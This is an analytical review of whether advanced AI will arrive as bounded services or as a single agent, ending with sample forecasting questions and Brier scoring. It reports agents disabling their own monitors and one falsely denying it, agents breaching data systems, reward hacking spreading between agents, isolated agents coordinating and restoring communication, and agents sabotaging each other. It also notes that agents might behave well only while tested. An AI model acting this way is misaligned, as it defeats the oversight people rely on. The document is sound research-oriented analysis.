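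These results make the single-agent picture somewhat more plausible, since an agent with circular preferences can't consistently pursue a goal. But they measure only stated preferences, and the model gives up nothing when it answers with a single letter. It could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. The models also learned from human writing, in which some outcomes are plainly better than others, so a larger model might give more consistent answers because it has learned that common ranking better. A stronger test would give an agent chances to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly while it was doing unrelated work, and see whether it gave up anything to do so.

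In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while one that loses track of its task should fail differently each time. They typically gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that is consistent across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance.

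For example, suppose an agent's code passes its one test in 60% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 0.4. The average score of 0.6 is 0.4 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. The other 0.24 is variance, and its share of the error is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. An agent that failed every time would have a variance share of zero.

Hägele and colleagues found that across science questions, safety questions and software repairs, models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The greater difficulty of long tasks does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same task were about as accurate as shorter ones but had less consistent errors. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent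 errors on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

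This favours Drexler on goals, but the incoherent share of errors can rise simply because an agent improves. In the one-test example, the share always equals the pass rate, so it would rise from 10% to 90% if the pass rate did. That can't explain the results for longer attempts, where accuracy was similar, but it is a reason not to use the share to compare coding agents of different ability. The share also doesn't measure how often a model fails, which can fall even as the remaining failures become more random. The growth in METR's horizons suggests that agents are getting better at completing long tasks.

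The tasks were also limited in what they could reveal, because each had a clear target and Hägele and colleagues didn't think that training had taught the models to aim at the wrong one. They say that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The frontier models they tested were from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Averaging over several attempts reduced the variance, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

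The two papers' findings are compatible. A large model may rank outcomes consistently when it has to answer with one letter, but still act inconsistently during a job with fifty steps. A single general agent would need both stable preferences and the ability to act on them for a long time. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of stable preferences, but Hägele and colleagues found a reason to doubt that models can act on them for that long.

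### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Some deployed agents have gone beyond what people asked them to do. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. That month's incidents also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls.

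In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

Nineteen cases are few compared with the very large number of jobs OpenAI's agents do, but they don't show how often agents exceed their tasks. OpenAI can only report the cases it notices, and it is less likely to notice one if the agent weakens its monitoring. The cases do show that deployed agents sometimes act beyond their tasks, though it is less clear why.

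An over-persistent agent tries too hard to finish a bounded task. Suppose somebody tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests by morning, and a monitor keeps blocking one of the agent's commands. The agent switches off the monitor, gets the program to pass and stops. Training could easily produce this behaviour if it rewarded agents for finishing and rarely penalised them for how they did it. That would be misdirected training, which Hägele and colleagues' tasks left out.

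An agent with an open-ended goal might switch off the same monitor for a different reason, such as staying free to act next month. The monitor's owner would see the same thing in both cases, and the immediate damage could be equally bad. But the over-persistent agent has no use for that freedom once the tests pass, while the agent with the open-ended goal has a reason to hide what it did, keep its access and wait.

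Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies to both agents, but on different scales. Even an agent with a one-night job has some reason to avoid interruption until morning. Drexler may be right that such an agent has much less to gain from resisting control, but a small gain can be enough to motivate resistance when an obstacle is easy to remove. The incidents therefore weaken Drexler's argument that bounded tasks are safe more than they weaken his forecast that tasks will stay bounded.

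### Telling persistence from a larger goal

Developers could distinguish persistence from other causes by running the same job many times, with and without an obstacle. Suppose an agent disables its monitor in 60 of 1,000 runs when the monitor blocks its work. If it does so in only 1 of 1,000 runs when the monitor isn't in the way, persistence explains nearly all of the behaviour. If it does so in 55, persistence explains very little, and developers should look for another cause, which might be as simple as a badly worded instruction.

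| What developers could change | Over-persistent agent | Agent with an open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | Violations nearly stop | Violations continue where they serve the goal |
| Leave its tools switched on after the task | It stops | It keeps working towards something |
| Offer access that the task doesn't need | It mostly ignores the offer | It takes the access if it might be useful later |
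| Give it many unrelated tasks | Its aim changes with the task | The same aim keeps coming back |
| Let it leave notes for later sessions | Notes about unfinished work | Notes that help later sessions pursue the same aim |
| Make the task conflict with a later advantage | It finishes the task | It gives up the task for the advantage |

The last test is probably the most informative, because an agent that cares too much about its current task shouldn't sabotage that task to gain something afterwards. If agents repeatedly did so, and the advantages they chose all served one purpose, that would be strong evidence of an open-ended goal rather than too much concern for the current task.

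Checking whether an agent breaks the rules in the same way every time would be less useful. Consistent violations are less likely to be random accidents, but an agent that is too persistent at its task could be just as consistent as one with a larger goal.

Passing these tests would be weaker evidence than failing them, because an agent with a long-term goal might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Records from ordinary work are a useful supplement because they include situations that nobody designed. OpenAI's two monitoring cases fit persistence somewhat better, because both agents were acting on instructions that they had stretched too far. The false denial is harder to classify, because an agent might deny a violation to protect a later plan or because it has learned that reports of trouble-free work earn higher rewards. Developers could distinguish between these explanations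 by checking whether agents also hide mistakes unrelated to their own freedom to act.

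## Could a network of services behave like a single agent?

Suppose that in 2030 a shipping company has no human staff. One AI service sets prices, another plans routes, and others buy fuel and answer customers. Each stops when its task ends, but together they raise the company's profits year after year, and no person decides whether they should continue. The company as a whole would look like an agent with an open-ended goal, even though its parts would look like Drexler's services. It would then be unclear which of the two futures had arrived.

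### General ability in a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome, called patchwork AGI, in which general ability first appears in a network of agents that individually lack it. In the paper's example, an orchestrator and three agents with different tools produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

They cite Drexler's model as a precedent but worry most about networks that nobody designed as a whole, because the developers of a planned system could build in safeguards. Such a network would need agents with different skills, which can come from their models, their tools and the software around them. It would also need shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. Engineers would have to build 1,225 connections to link every pair among 50 agents separately,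 but only one per agent with a common protocol.

Delegation also has to be cheap. If a specialist would save an agent 50 cents on a job, but finding the specialist and checking its work costs a dollar, the agent will do the job itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect networks to stay sparse while such costs are high, and to grow very quickly if standards bring them close to zero. Finally, something has to match tasks to skills, such as an orchestrator or a market where agents buy skills from one another. A better orchestrator could make general ability appear suddenly, because the network would already have the skills.

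A network that behaves like a single agent might go unnoticed at first, because a test of any one member would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields when no member could solve them alone. Such a network could include people who supply some of the missing skills, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people do only narrow jobs.

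The hypothesis depends on there being a period when networks are general and single agents are not. In late 2026 that was still possible, since the best single model failed on most freelance projects. But general models were improving quickly, and teams of agents often did no better than one agent with the same budget. In the financial example, a developer might also be able to replace the four agents with one that had all the tools, if all four ran on the same model.

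### When a group counts as an agent

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to more capable systems, suggesting that many AGIs could form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. The concept of a group agent comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List requires an agent to represent both how things are and how it would like them to be, and to be able to act on these representations. A company might qualify through its accounts, its targets and the work of its staff. Other philosophers think we only talk as if groups had intentions.

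Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to organise a large group of AGIs. In a market, prices coordinate agents that each pursue their own aims. Under central control, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. The employees might all be copies of one agent. The centralised group looks much more like a single agent, but Genewein and colleagues leave open where each form would arise. They also say that specialisation in current AI collectives is often superficial, and that the collectives' gains often come from working in parallel.

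### The automated chief executive

Ngo expects companies to replace their managers with AI, which could turn a market of services into a centralised group. Anthropic also expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. Ngo worries about an overseer that uses the other services to pursue a goal such as maximising shareholder value. In *Comments on CAIS*, he adds that the overseer would be harder for developers to bound than the other services, because its training would probably need episodes of any length.

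The lower-level services might not share the overseer's goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that the goals of AI-run corporations will generally match those of their senior agents, because junior agents have less power over what the corporation does. But a large, united group of junior agents might impose its own goals if the senior agents needed its work.

Drexler would probably reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. One service might propose a plan for the next quarter, another estimate its effects, a third look for faults and a fourth divide the budget. All four would then stop. This removes the single planner with a long-term goal, but not necessarily the goal itself. If a program starts four new services each quarter with the same instruction to raise the share price, the company will pursue a higher share price for as long as the program runs.

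The company's work therefore stays bounded if people review it each quarter and sometimes decline to renew the instruction, but not if they approve everything unread. A company that plans one quarter at a time might also neglect investments that take years to pay off, so its owners would have a reason to lengthen the planning period.

### Rational members, irrational group

In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler rejects the assumption that a system of rational agents must act as one rational agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One condition is that its preferences don't form a cycle. Every member of a group can meet this condition while the group's collective preferences still form a cycle.

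Suppose three services vote on how a company should spend its spare money:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Cut prices | Advertise | Research |
| Marketing | Advertise | Research | Cut prices |
| Engineering | Research | Cut prices | Advertise |

Pricing and Engineering prefer cutting prices to advertising, Pricing and Marketing prefer advertising to research, and Marketing and Engineering prefer research to cutting prices. Each service ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

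If the services vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. For example, starting with price cuts against advertising leads to research, while starting with advertising against research leads to price cuts. The group could also waste money indefinitely. If it has chosen research, a majority might pay a dollar to switch to advertising, another dollar to switch to price cuts, and a third dollar to return to research.

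But a group can also be perfectly consistent, for instance if Engineering makes every decision. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose treating a group as an agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as one agent.

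When countries followed the median vote, the model that treated them as agents had errors 88.6% smaller than a baseline that assumed no change. Under a more elaborate rule designed to make citizens vote honestly, its errors were 95.0% smaller. But when each country followed a randomly chosen citizen, the model's predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. How agent-like the countries were therefore depended heavily on the decision rule. The simulation was fairly favourable to collective agency, because people can compromise more easily on an amount of pollution than on three unrelated projects.

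Jørgensen and colleagues also show how a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. In actor-critic learning, a common training method, an actor chooses the actions that a critic rates most highly, while the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to maximise reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of the method, the pair acts like an agent that does try to maximise it. So a company could have a harmful aim even if inspectors found that the aim of every service in it was harmless.

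Drexler expects researchers to learn about such accidental agents from many smaller failures. He thinks developers can prevent collusion, because a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. Current agents are less fixed, because they respond to what they read even when their weights don't change.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how much agents change when they see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each design in advance. The agents had to write programs, but each problem included a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

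When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could read their teammates' earlier submissions and see whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But 33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

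These experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. A later one varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and included other models:

| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheats | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

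Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but they can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected one. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

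Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

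Behavior on new problems is more relevant to collective goals. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents continued in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit mostly stayed with the conversation in which it formed, which is weak evidence of a lasting group aim. However, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so other habits might last longer.

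### Correlation without a shared purpose

Copies of an AI model can fail together without cooperating, because they respond similarly to the same situation. Vaid's agents also influenced one another, but that doesn't by itself show that they were working together, since people can copy a tax dodge from their neighbours without conspiring.

A Google DeepMind experiment looks more like the tax dodge. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and shared their successful answers in a library. When one agent found a flaw in the grading system, a way to exploit it spread through the library, and some agents adopted it under competitive pressure. The Next Web reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite being told not to. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% opposed the cheating. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others and filed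 complaints, but had no power to stop it. Because the agents disagreed so openly, it is hard to describe them as parts of a single agent.

Even copies of one model may work against each other. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting goals in the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and sometimes resorted to sabotage. Kokotajlo had argued that copies of ChatGPT share largely the same values, but in this experiment the agents' assigned goals mattered more than any values they shared.

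The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence of a shared purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. According to Notebookcheck, one agent whose computing budget was running out passed its work to a successor. Anderson reports that the agents restored their means of communication after OpenAI unknowingly cleared it.

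Redwood Research points out that selfish agents can coordinate, just as selfish people can work for a company. Many of the agents that took risks also had little to lose, because they were near the end of their budgets or thought they had already failed. But the group pursued a common aim that outlasted some of its members. The aim was narrow, to get passing scores on a test, and activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended. By then the effort had produced little of use. For a few days, these agents probably came close to being a collective agent with a bounded goal, another outcome that fits neither of the original pictures.

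Anderson expects future groups to have more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He accepts that the incident is mixed evidence for this prediction, because the group's goal never grew. His warning about correlated failures doesn't depend on the prediction. If the agents and the system that monitors them all run on one model, the same situation could mislead them all at once, so he recommends monitoring agents with a different model.

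### Signs of a collective agent

The table compares a market of services with a collective agent on four signs that outsiders could look for.

| What to check | Market of services | Collective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt it? | Each owner can stop their own services | The remaining parts resist or work around a shutdown |
| Do the parts refuse or compete? | They turn down jobs, undercut rivals and report violations | They give up their own tasks or rewards for a common aim |
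| What happens when someone replaces the parts? | The new services work for whoever pays them | The new parts continue the same aim |
| Does one model run most of the parts? | Possibly | Possibly |

It is hard to tell whether a network is resisting shutdown. Nobody can switch off the world wheat market, yet it has no goal of its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show mathematically in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents may resist shutdown even if each member would accept it alone. Tomašev and colleagues say that stopping a network safely requires a record of every task its agents have delegated to others. Without that record, an owner might stop an orchestrator while its helpers kept working, and could mistake poor record-keeping for resistance.

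Competition inside a system is good evidence of a market only if it affects what the system does. Two route planners in the shipping company could compete for every job while both served the same plan to raise profits. A service's refusal to do a job is more informative. If the fuel-buying service declined an illegal purchase and the company then dropped the plan, the services would have real power over the company, but not if the company just replaced that service with one that complied.

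Testing whether a network survives when its parts are replaced can also mislead, since a market survives when its suppliers change. Removing the demand is a better test. If customers stopped paying for shipping, independent services would stop or find other clients with other aims, while a collective agent might move together into another business and keep trying to increase its profits.

Of the four signs, the number of underlying models is the weakest evidence of whether a network has a single purpose. Anthropic's agents quarrelled even though they were all Claude, and a company with a strong chief executive could coordinate models from ten suppliers. But sharing one model makes the parts more likely to fail together and may make cooperation easier, so the number of models is worth recording separately from the other three signs.

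## How can the disagreement be turned into forecasts that can be scored?

Drexler and his critics can each point to events since 2019 that support their view, partly because nobody wrote down at the time what would count as a failure. Scoring a forecast requires a probability given before the outcome is known, and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event happened.

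### What forecasters already ask

Metaculus and Manifold, two popular forecasting sites, don't seem to have a question on whether general AI will arrive as services or as a single agent, so the simplest option, using an existing forecast, is probably unavailable. In late October 2026, a Metaculus page of AGI questions listed 22, mostly about when general AI would arrive, who would build it, and what would happen to jobs, incomes and population afterwards.

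Some forecasting questions assume that general AI will be a single system. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* counts only a "single unified software system", not a collection of sub-systems that each specialise in one of the tests. The site's more demanding question about general AI, which appears on Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has the same condition. If separate services could together pass every test, both questions would stay open.

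Asking the demanding question again without the word "unified" would be useful. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a unified system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If they expected a system of any kind in 2028, the difference between the two dates would directly estimate how far ahead of a unified system services might arrive. If both dates were the same, they would be expecting general ability to arrive in a single system.

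There are more forecasts about control. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) stood at 33%, with 59 forecasters. An earlier copy of the page showed 50%, with 54 forecasters and a range of 17% to 74%, so the estimate is not very stable. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) stood at 3%. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic. Neither forecast covers whether the dominant power would own one integrated system or many services.

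The forecasting question closest to Drexler's picture is in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. The question is whether there will be a time when AI has automated over 70% of the work Americans did in 2023, but no single model uses more than 5% of all AI computing power. At least 20 models would have to share that power. The list marks this question as possibly unresolvable, which seems right, since companies rarely publish how much computing power each model uses. The wording also doesn't specify whether a thousand fine-tuned copies of a model count as one model.

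Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model* stood at 89%, with only three traders. A win on any recognised benchmark was enough for a yes, and the multi-agent system's budget was unlimited. One trader cited a Microsoft system with more than 100 agents that scored 88.45% on a cybersecurity test, where Claude Mythos alone scored 83.1%. The trader added that requiring identical budgets could change the estimate. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that multi-agent systems perform better on the same budget.

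### From a slogan to a question

Almost any outcome could satisfy the typical claim in this debate that "services will dominate". "Dominate" could mean having the most products, the most revenue or the best quality, and a company could sell one model under ten names and call it ten services.

The first step is to choose between integration, goals and control. If the claim is about integration, it implies that different models do better together than one model does alone. The next step is to find something measurable, such as success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. With a source, a date and a threshold, the claim becomes:

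> On 31 December 2027, will the best published score on the Remote Labor Index by a system of two or more different models be at least five percentage points higher than the best score by a system that uses only one model?

The last step is to settle the borderline cases before anyone makes a forecast:

- Copies of a model count as one model, whatever their instructions. So does a mixture-of-experts model that its developer trained as a whole. A fine-tuned version counts as a different model.
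- The combined system may cost at most 1.5 times as much per project as the single-model system.
- If a developer won't disclose what a system contains, its score doesn't count for either side.
- If one model alone scores above 90%, the comparison switches to cost. The answer is then yes if a combined system comes within one point of the best single-model score for at least 20% less money.
- If nobody has tested a combined system, the question is void.

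Without the last rule, Drexler's critics would win whenever researchers lost interest in the benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, uses a similar process. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's writers drafted several versions of each question. For each version, they imagined cases where it would resolve yes although the intended event hadn't happened, and cases where it would resolve no although it had. They also changed thresholds that made the answer almost certain. If the question above required a lead of 40 points instead of five, nearly everyone would say no, and we would learn very little from the result.

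Making a forecasting question more specific can still leave a borderline case open. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, a user suggested asking whether "multiple LLMs tied together" would become more common (an LLM is a large language model). An automated assistant turned this into a question about whether at least three of four named major labs would release such systems before 2027. The example behind the question was Grok 4.2, which has a four-agent setup, but the wording doesn't settle whether four copies of one model count. The question could therefore resolve yes even if none of the systems included a specialist model.

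### Eight sample questions

The question about the Remote Labor Index is the first of eight. The other seven resolve on 31 December 2028. "Leading developers" means the five companies with the highest scores on the Remote Labor Index at the end of 2027. A panel of three people settles disputes. Each side chooses one member, and those two choose the third. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a similar body, a "resolution council", for questions that can't be answered from published sources.

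1. Different models together: the question above, with its rules.
2. Cost: the panel chooses ten kinds of office work, and each side enters a system. Will a set of specialist models handle a million requests of each kind for at least 20% less than one general model? The cost includes training, routing and checking, and the specialists' average quality may be at most one point lower.
3. Specialist performance: the panel draws by lot one new test each in chemistry, materials science, medicine, law and astronomy. Each test must have at least 1,000 unpublished questions. Will a specialist model beat the best general model by five points in at least three of the five fields? A specialist is a model whose developer gave it further training mainly in that field, and both sides get the same tools.
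4. Equal-budget teamwork: the panel takes the newest model from each leading developer and tests the best of them on financial research, software repair, web research, office work, planning and proofs. Will a team of agents beat a single agent by five points on at least four of the six, with the same budget? The team may consist of copies. The single agent may make repeated attempts and clear its context.
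5. Task length: will at least two leading developers sell an agent that, by default, can work on one instruction for 30 days with no end date, spending limit or scheduled human approval? The official documentation decides, and a monthly cap on the customer's account counts as a spending limit.
6. Learning in use: will any leading developer sell a general model whose weights change within a day in response to a customer's work, with no test of the new version before it continues? Notes and other external memory don't count. The developer's documentation or an independent evaluator's report decides.
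7. Concentration: will more than half of the world's spending on generative AI in 2028 go to products built on one company's models? The panel names the market estimate it will use in advance.
8. Collective control: will METR, or another evaluator with access to the records, report that at least 100 deployed agents pursued a common aim that nobody had assigned, and continued for at least seven days after their operator tried to stop them?

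The table gives a probability of yes for each question under each future. These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates, and people on each side should replace them with their own. A ratio above 1 favours services.

| Question | Bears on | Yes, if services prevail | Yes, if a single agent prevails | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different models together | Integration | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
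| 2. Cost | Integration | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 3. Specialist performance | Integration | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 4. Equal-budget teamwork | Integration | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 5. Task length | Goals | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 6. Learning in use | Integration | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 7. Concentration | Control | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8. Collective control | Goals | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

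The task-length question is about what owners allow agents to do, because a question about what agents are able to do would be much less useful. Both futures probably include agents that can finish month-long tasks, so a forecast of METR's time horizon would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The concentration question can't distinguish between the two futures, but control is important in itself. The answer can also depend on the rule for crediting sales to companies. At the end of 2023, no company had more than half of the market by its own sales, but under the rule in question 7, OpenAI would have had well over half, because most of Microsoft's sales came from products built on OpenAI's models.

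The Hugging Face incident would not count as a yes for question 8, because the agents worked together for only a few days.

### Scoring the forecasters

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to yes, and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, while someone who is certain and wrong gets 1.

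Here is how two forecasters would do if they used the probabilities above and three of the questions resolved as shown:

| Question | Outcome | Services forecaster | Score | Single-agent forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models together | No | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Equal-budget teamwork | Yes | 0.45 | 0.303 | 0.30 | 0.490 |
| Task length | No | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
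| Average | | | 0.162 | | 0.297 |

The services forecaster does better overall, mainly because the other forecaster expected agents without limits and was wrong.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

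A few questions are not enough, though. Suppose the services forecaster is right that questions like the first have a 40% chance of yes. The rival who says 20% will do worse in the long run, but only by an average of 0.04 per question (the square of the difference between their probabilities), which luck can easily hide. It would take about 96 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck. For questions like the fifth, where the forecasters say 15% and 60%, about ten would be enough. It is therefore much better to find ten or so questions on which the two sides strongly disagree than to write a hundred on which they nearly agree.

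### Combining the results

Brier scores compare forecasters, but one can compare the two futures by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each result, provided the results are independent of one another under each future. If the first three questions met this condition and all resolved yes, each with a ratio of 2, the evidence would favour services by 8 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would then be 89% confident in services.

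This is correct only if the three results are independent given each future. If we assume that services will prevail, learning the answer to one question must not change our forecasts for the others, and the same must hold if we assume a single agent. That independence is unlikely here, because one very good, cheap general model could make all three answers no, and a disappointing year for general models could make them all yes.

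Suppose that, in either future, there is a 50% chance that one such event decides all three questions together. Otherwise they are independent. The probability of three yeses is then

- if services prevail: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.232
- if a single agent prevails: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

The combined ratio is 0.232/0.104, or about 2.2, which raises a 50% probability to only 69%. Together, the three results are then only slightly stronger evidence than one. If one event always decided all three, the ratio would be exactly 2.

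Asking for each probability given the earlier answers avoids this mistake. In the example, after one yes, a second yes has a probability of 0.7 if services prevail and 0.6 if a single agent does, so its ratio is about 1.17 instead of 2. After two yeses, a third is slightly more likely in the single-agent future, with a ratio of 0.96. Multiplying 2 × 1.17 × 0.96 gives the same 2.2.

Nobody knows how strongly such results depend on one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that if evaluators find power-seeking AI, it is more likely that AI can also write and deploy AI by itself, but they didn't measure how much more likely. A cautious approach is to group questions that share an obvious cause and count only the most informative result from each group. The first three sample questions would form one group, and task length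 could be in another.

### Finding more informative questions

McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view of an "ultimate question". A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. They also express this value as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

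A simple version measures uncertainty as q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the services future. For someone with even odds, this starts at 0.25. By the illustrative numbers, the task-length question has a 37.5% chance of resolving yes, which would lower q to 0.20. A no would raise q to 0.68. The average uncertainty afterwards would be

0.375 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.625 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.196

so this question would remove about 22% of the original uncertainty. The first question would remove about 5%, and the concentration question none.

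McCaslin and colleagues looked for such questions by interviewing 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named earlier events that seemed at least 10% likely and estimated how much each would change their answer. These estimates form a conditional tree, a diagram of events and the probabilities that follow from them. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters judged how informative each question was.

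They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

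This comparison favoured the new questions, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote them to inform a forecast about extinction, whereas people on forecasting sites often ask questions that simply interest them. Only eight people judged the questions, some of them very quickly. The best new question, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffective response, would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, compared with about 0.3% for the best one from the forecasting sites.

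Still, the method would suit this debate. An interviewer could ask Drexler which event with at least a 10% chance of happening before 2030 would most raise his probability of a single general agent, then ask Ngo and Shah which would most lower theirs. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), forecasters also estimate the chance of extinction if a given event happens and if it doesn't. Similar pairs of estimates could link each of the eight sample questions to an ultimate question, such as whether one integrated system will do most cognitive work in pursuit of open-ended goals by 2040.

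Good questions may not bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI and had them study and discuss it for eight weeks. The median concerned participant's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments in the project hadn't caused their changes. Both groups took the project seriously. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

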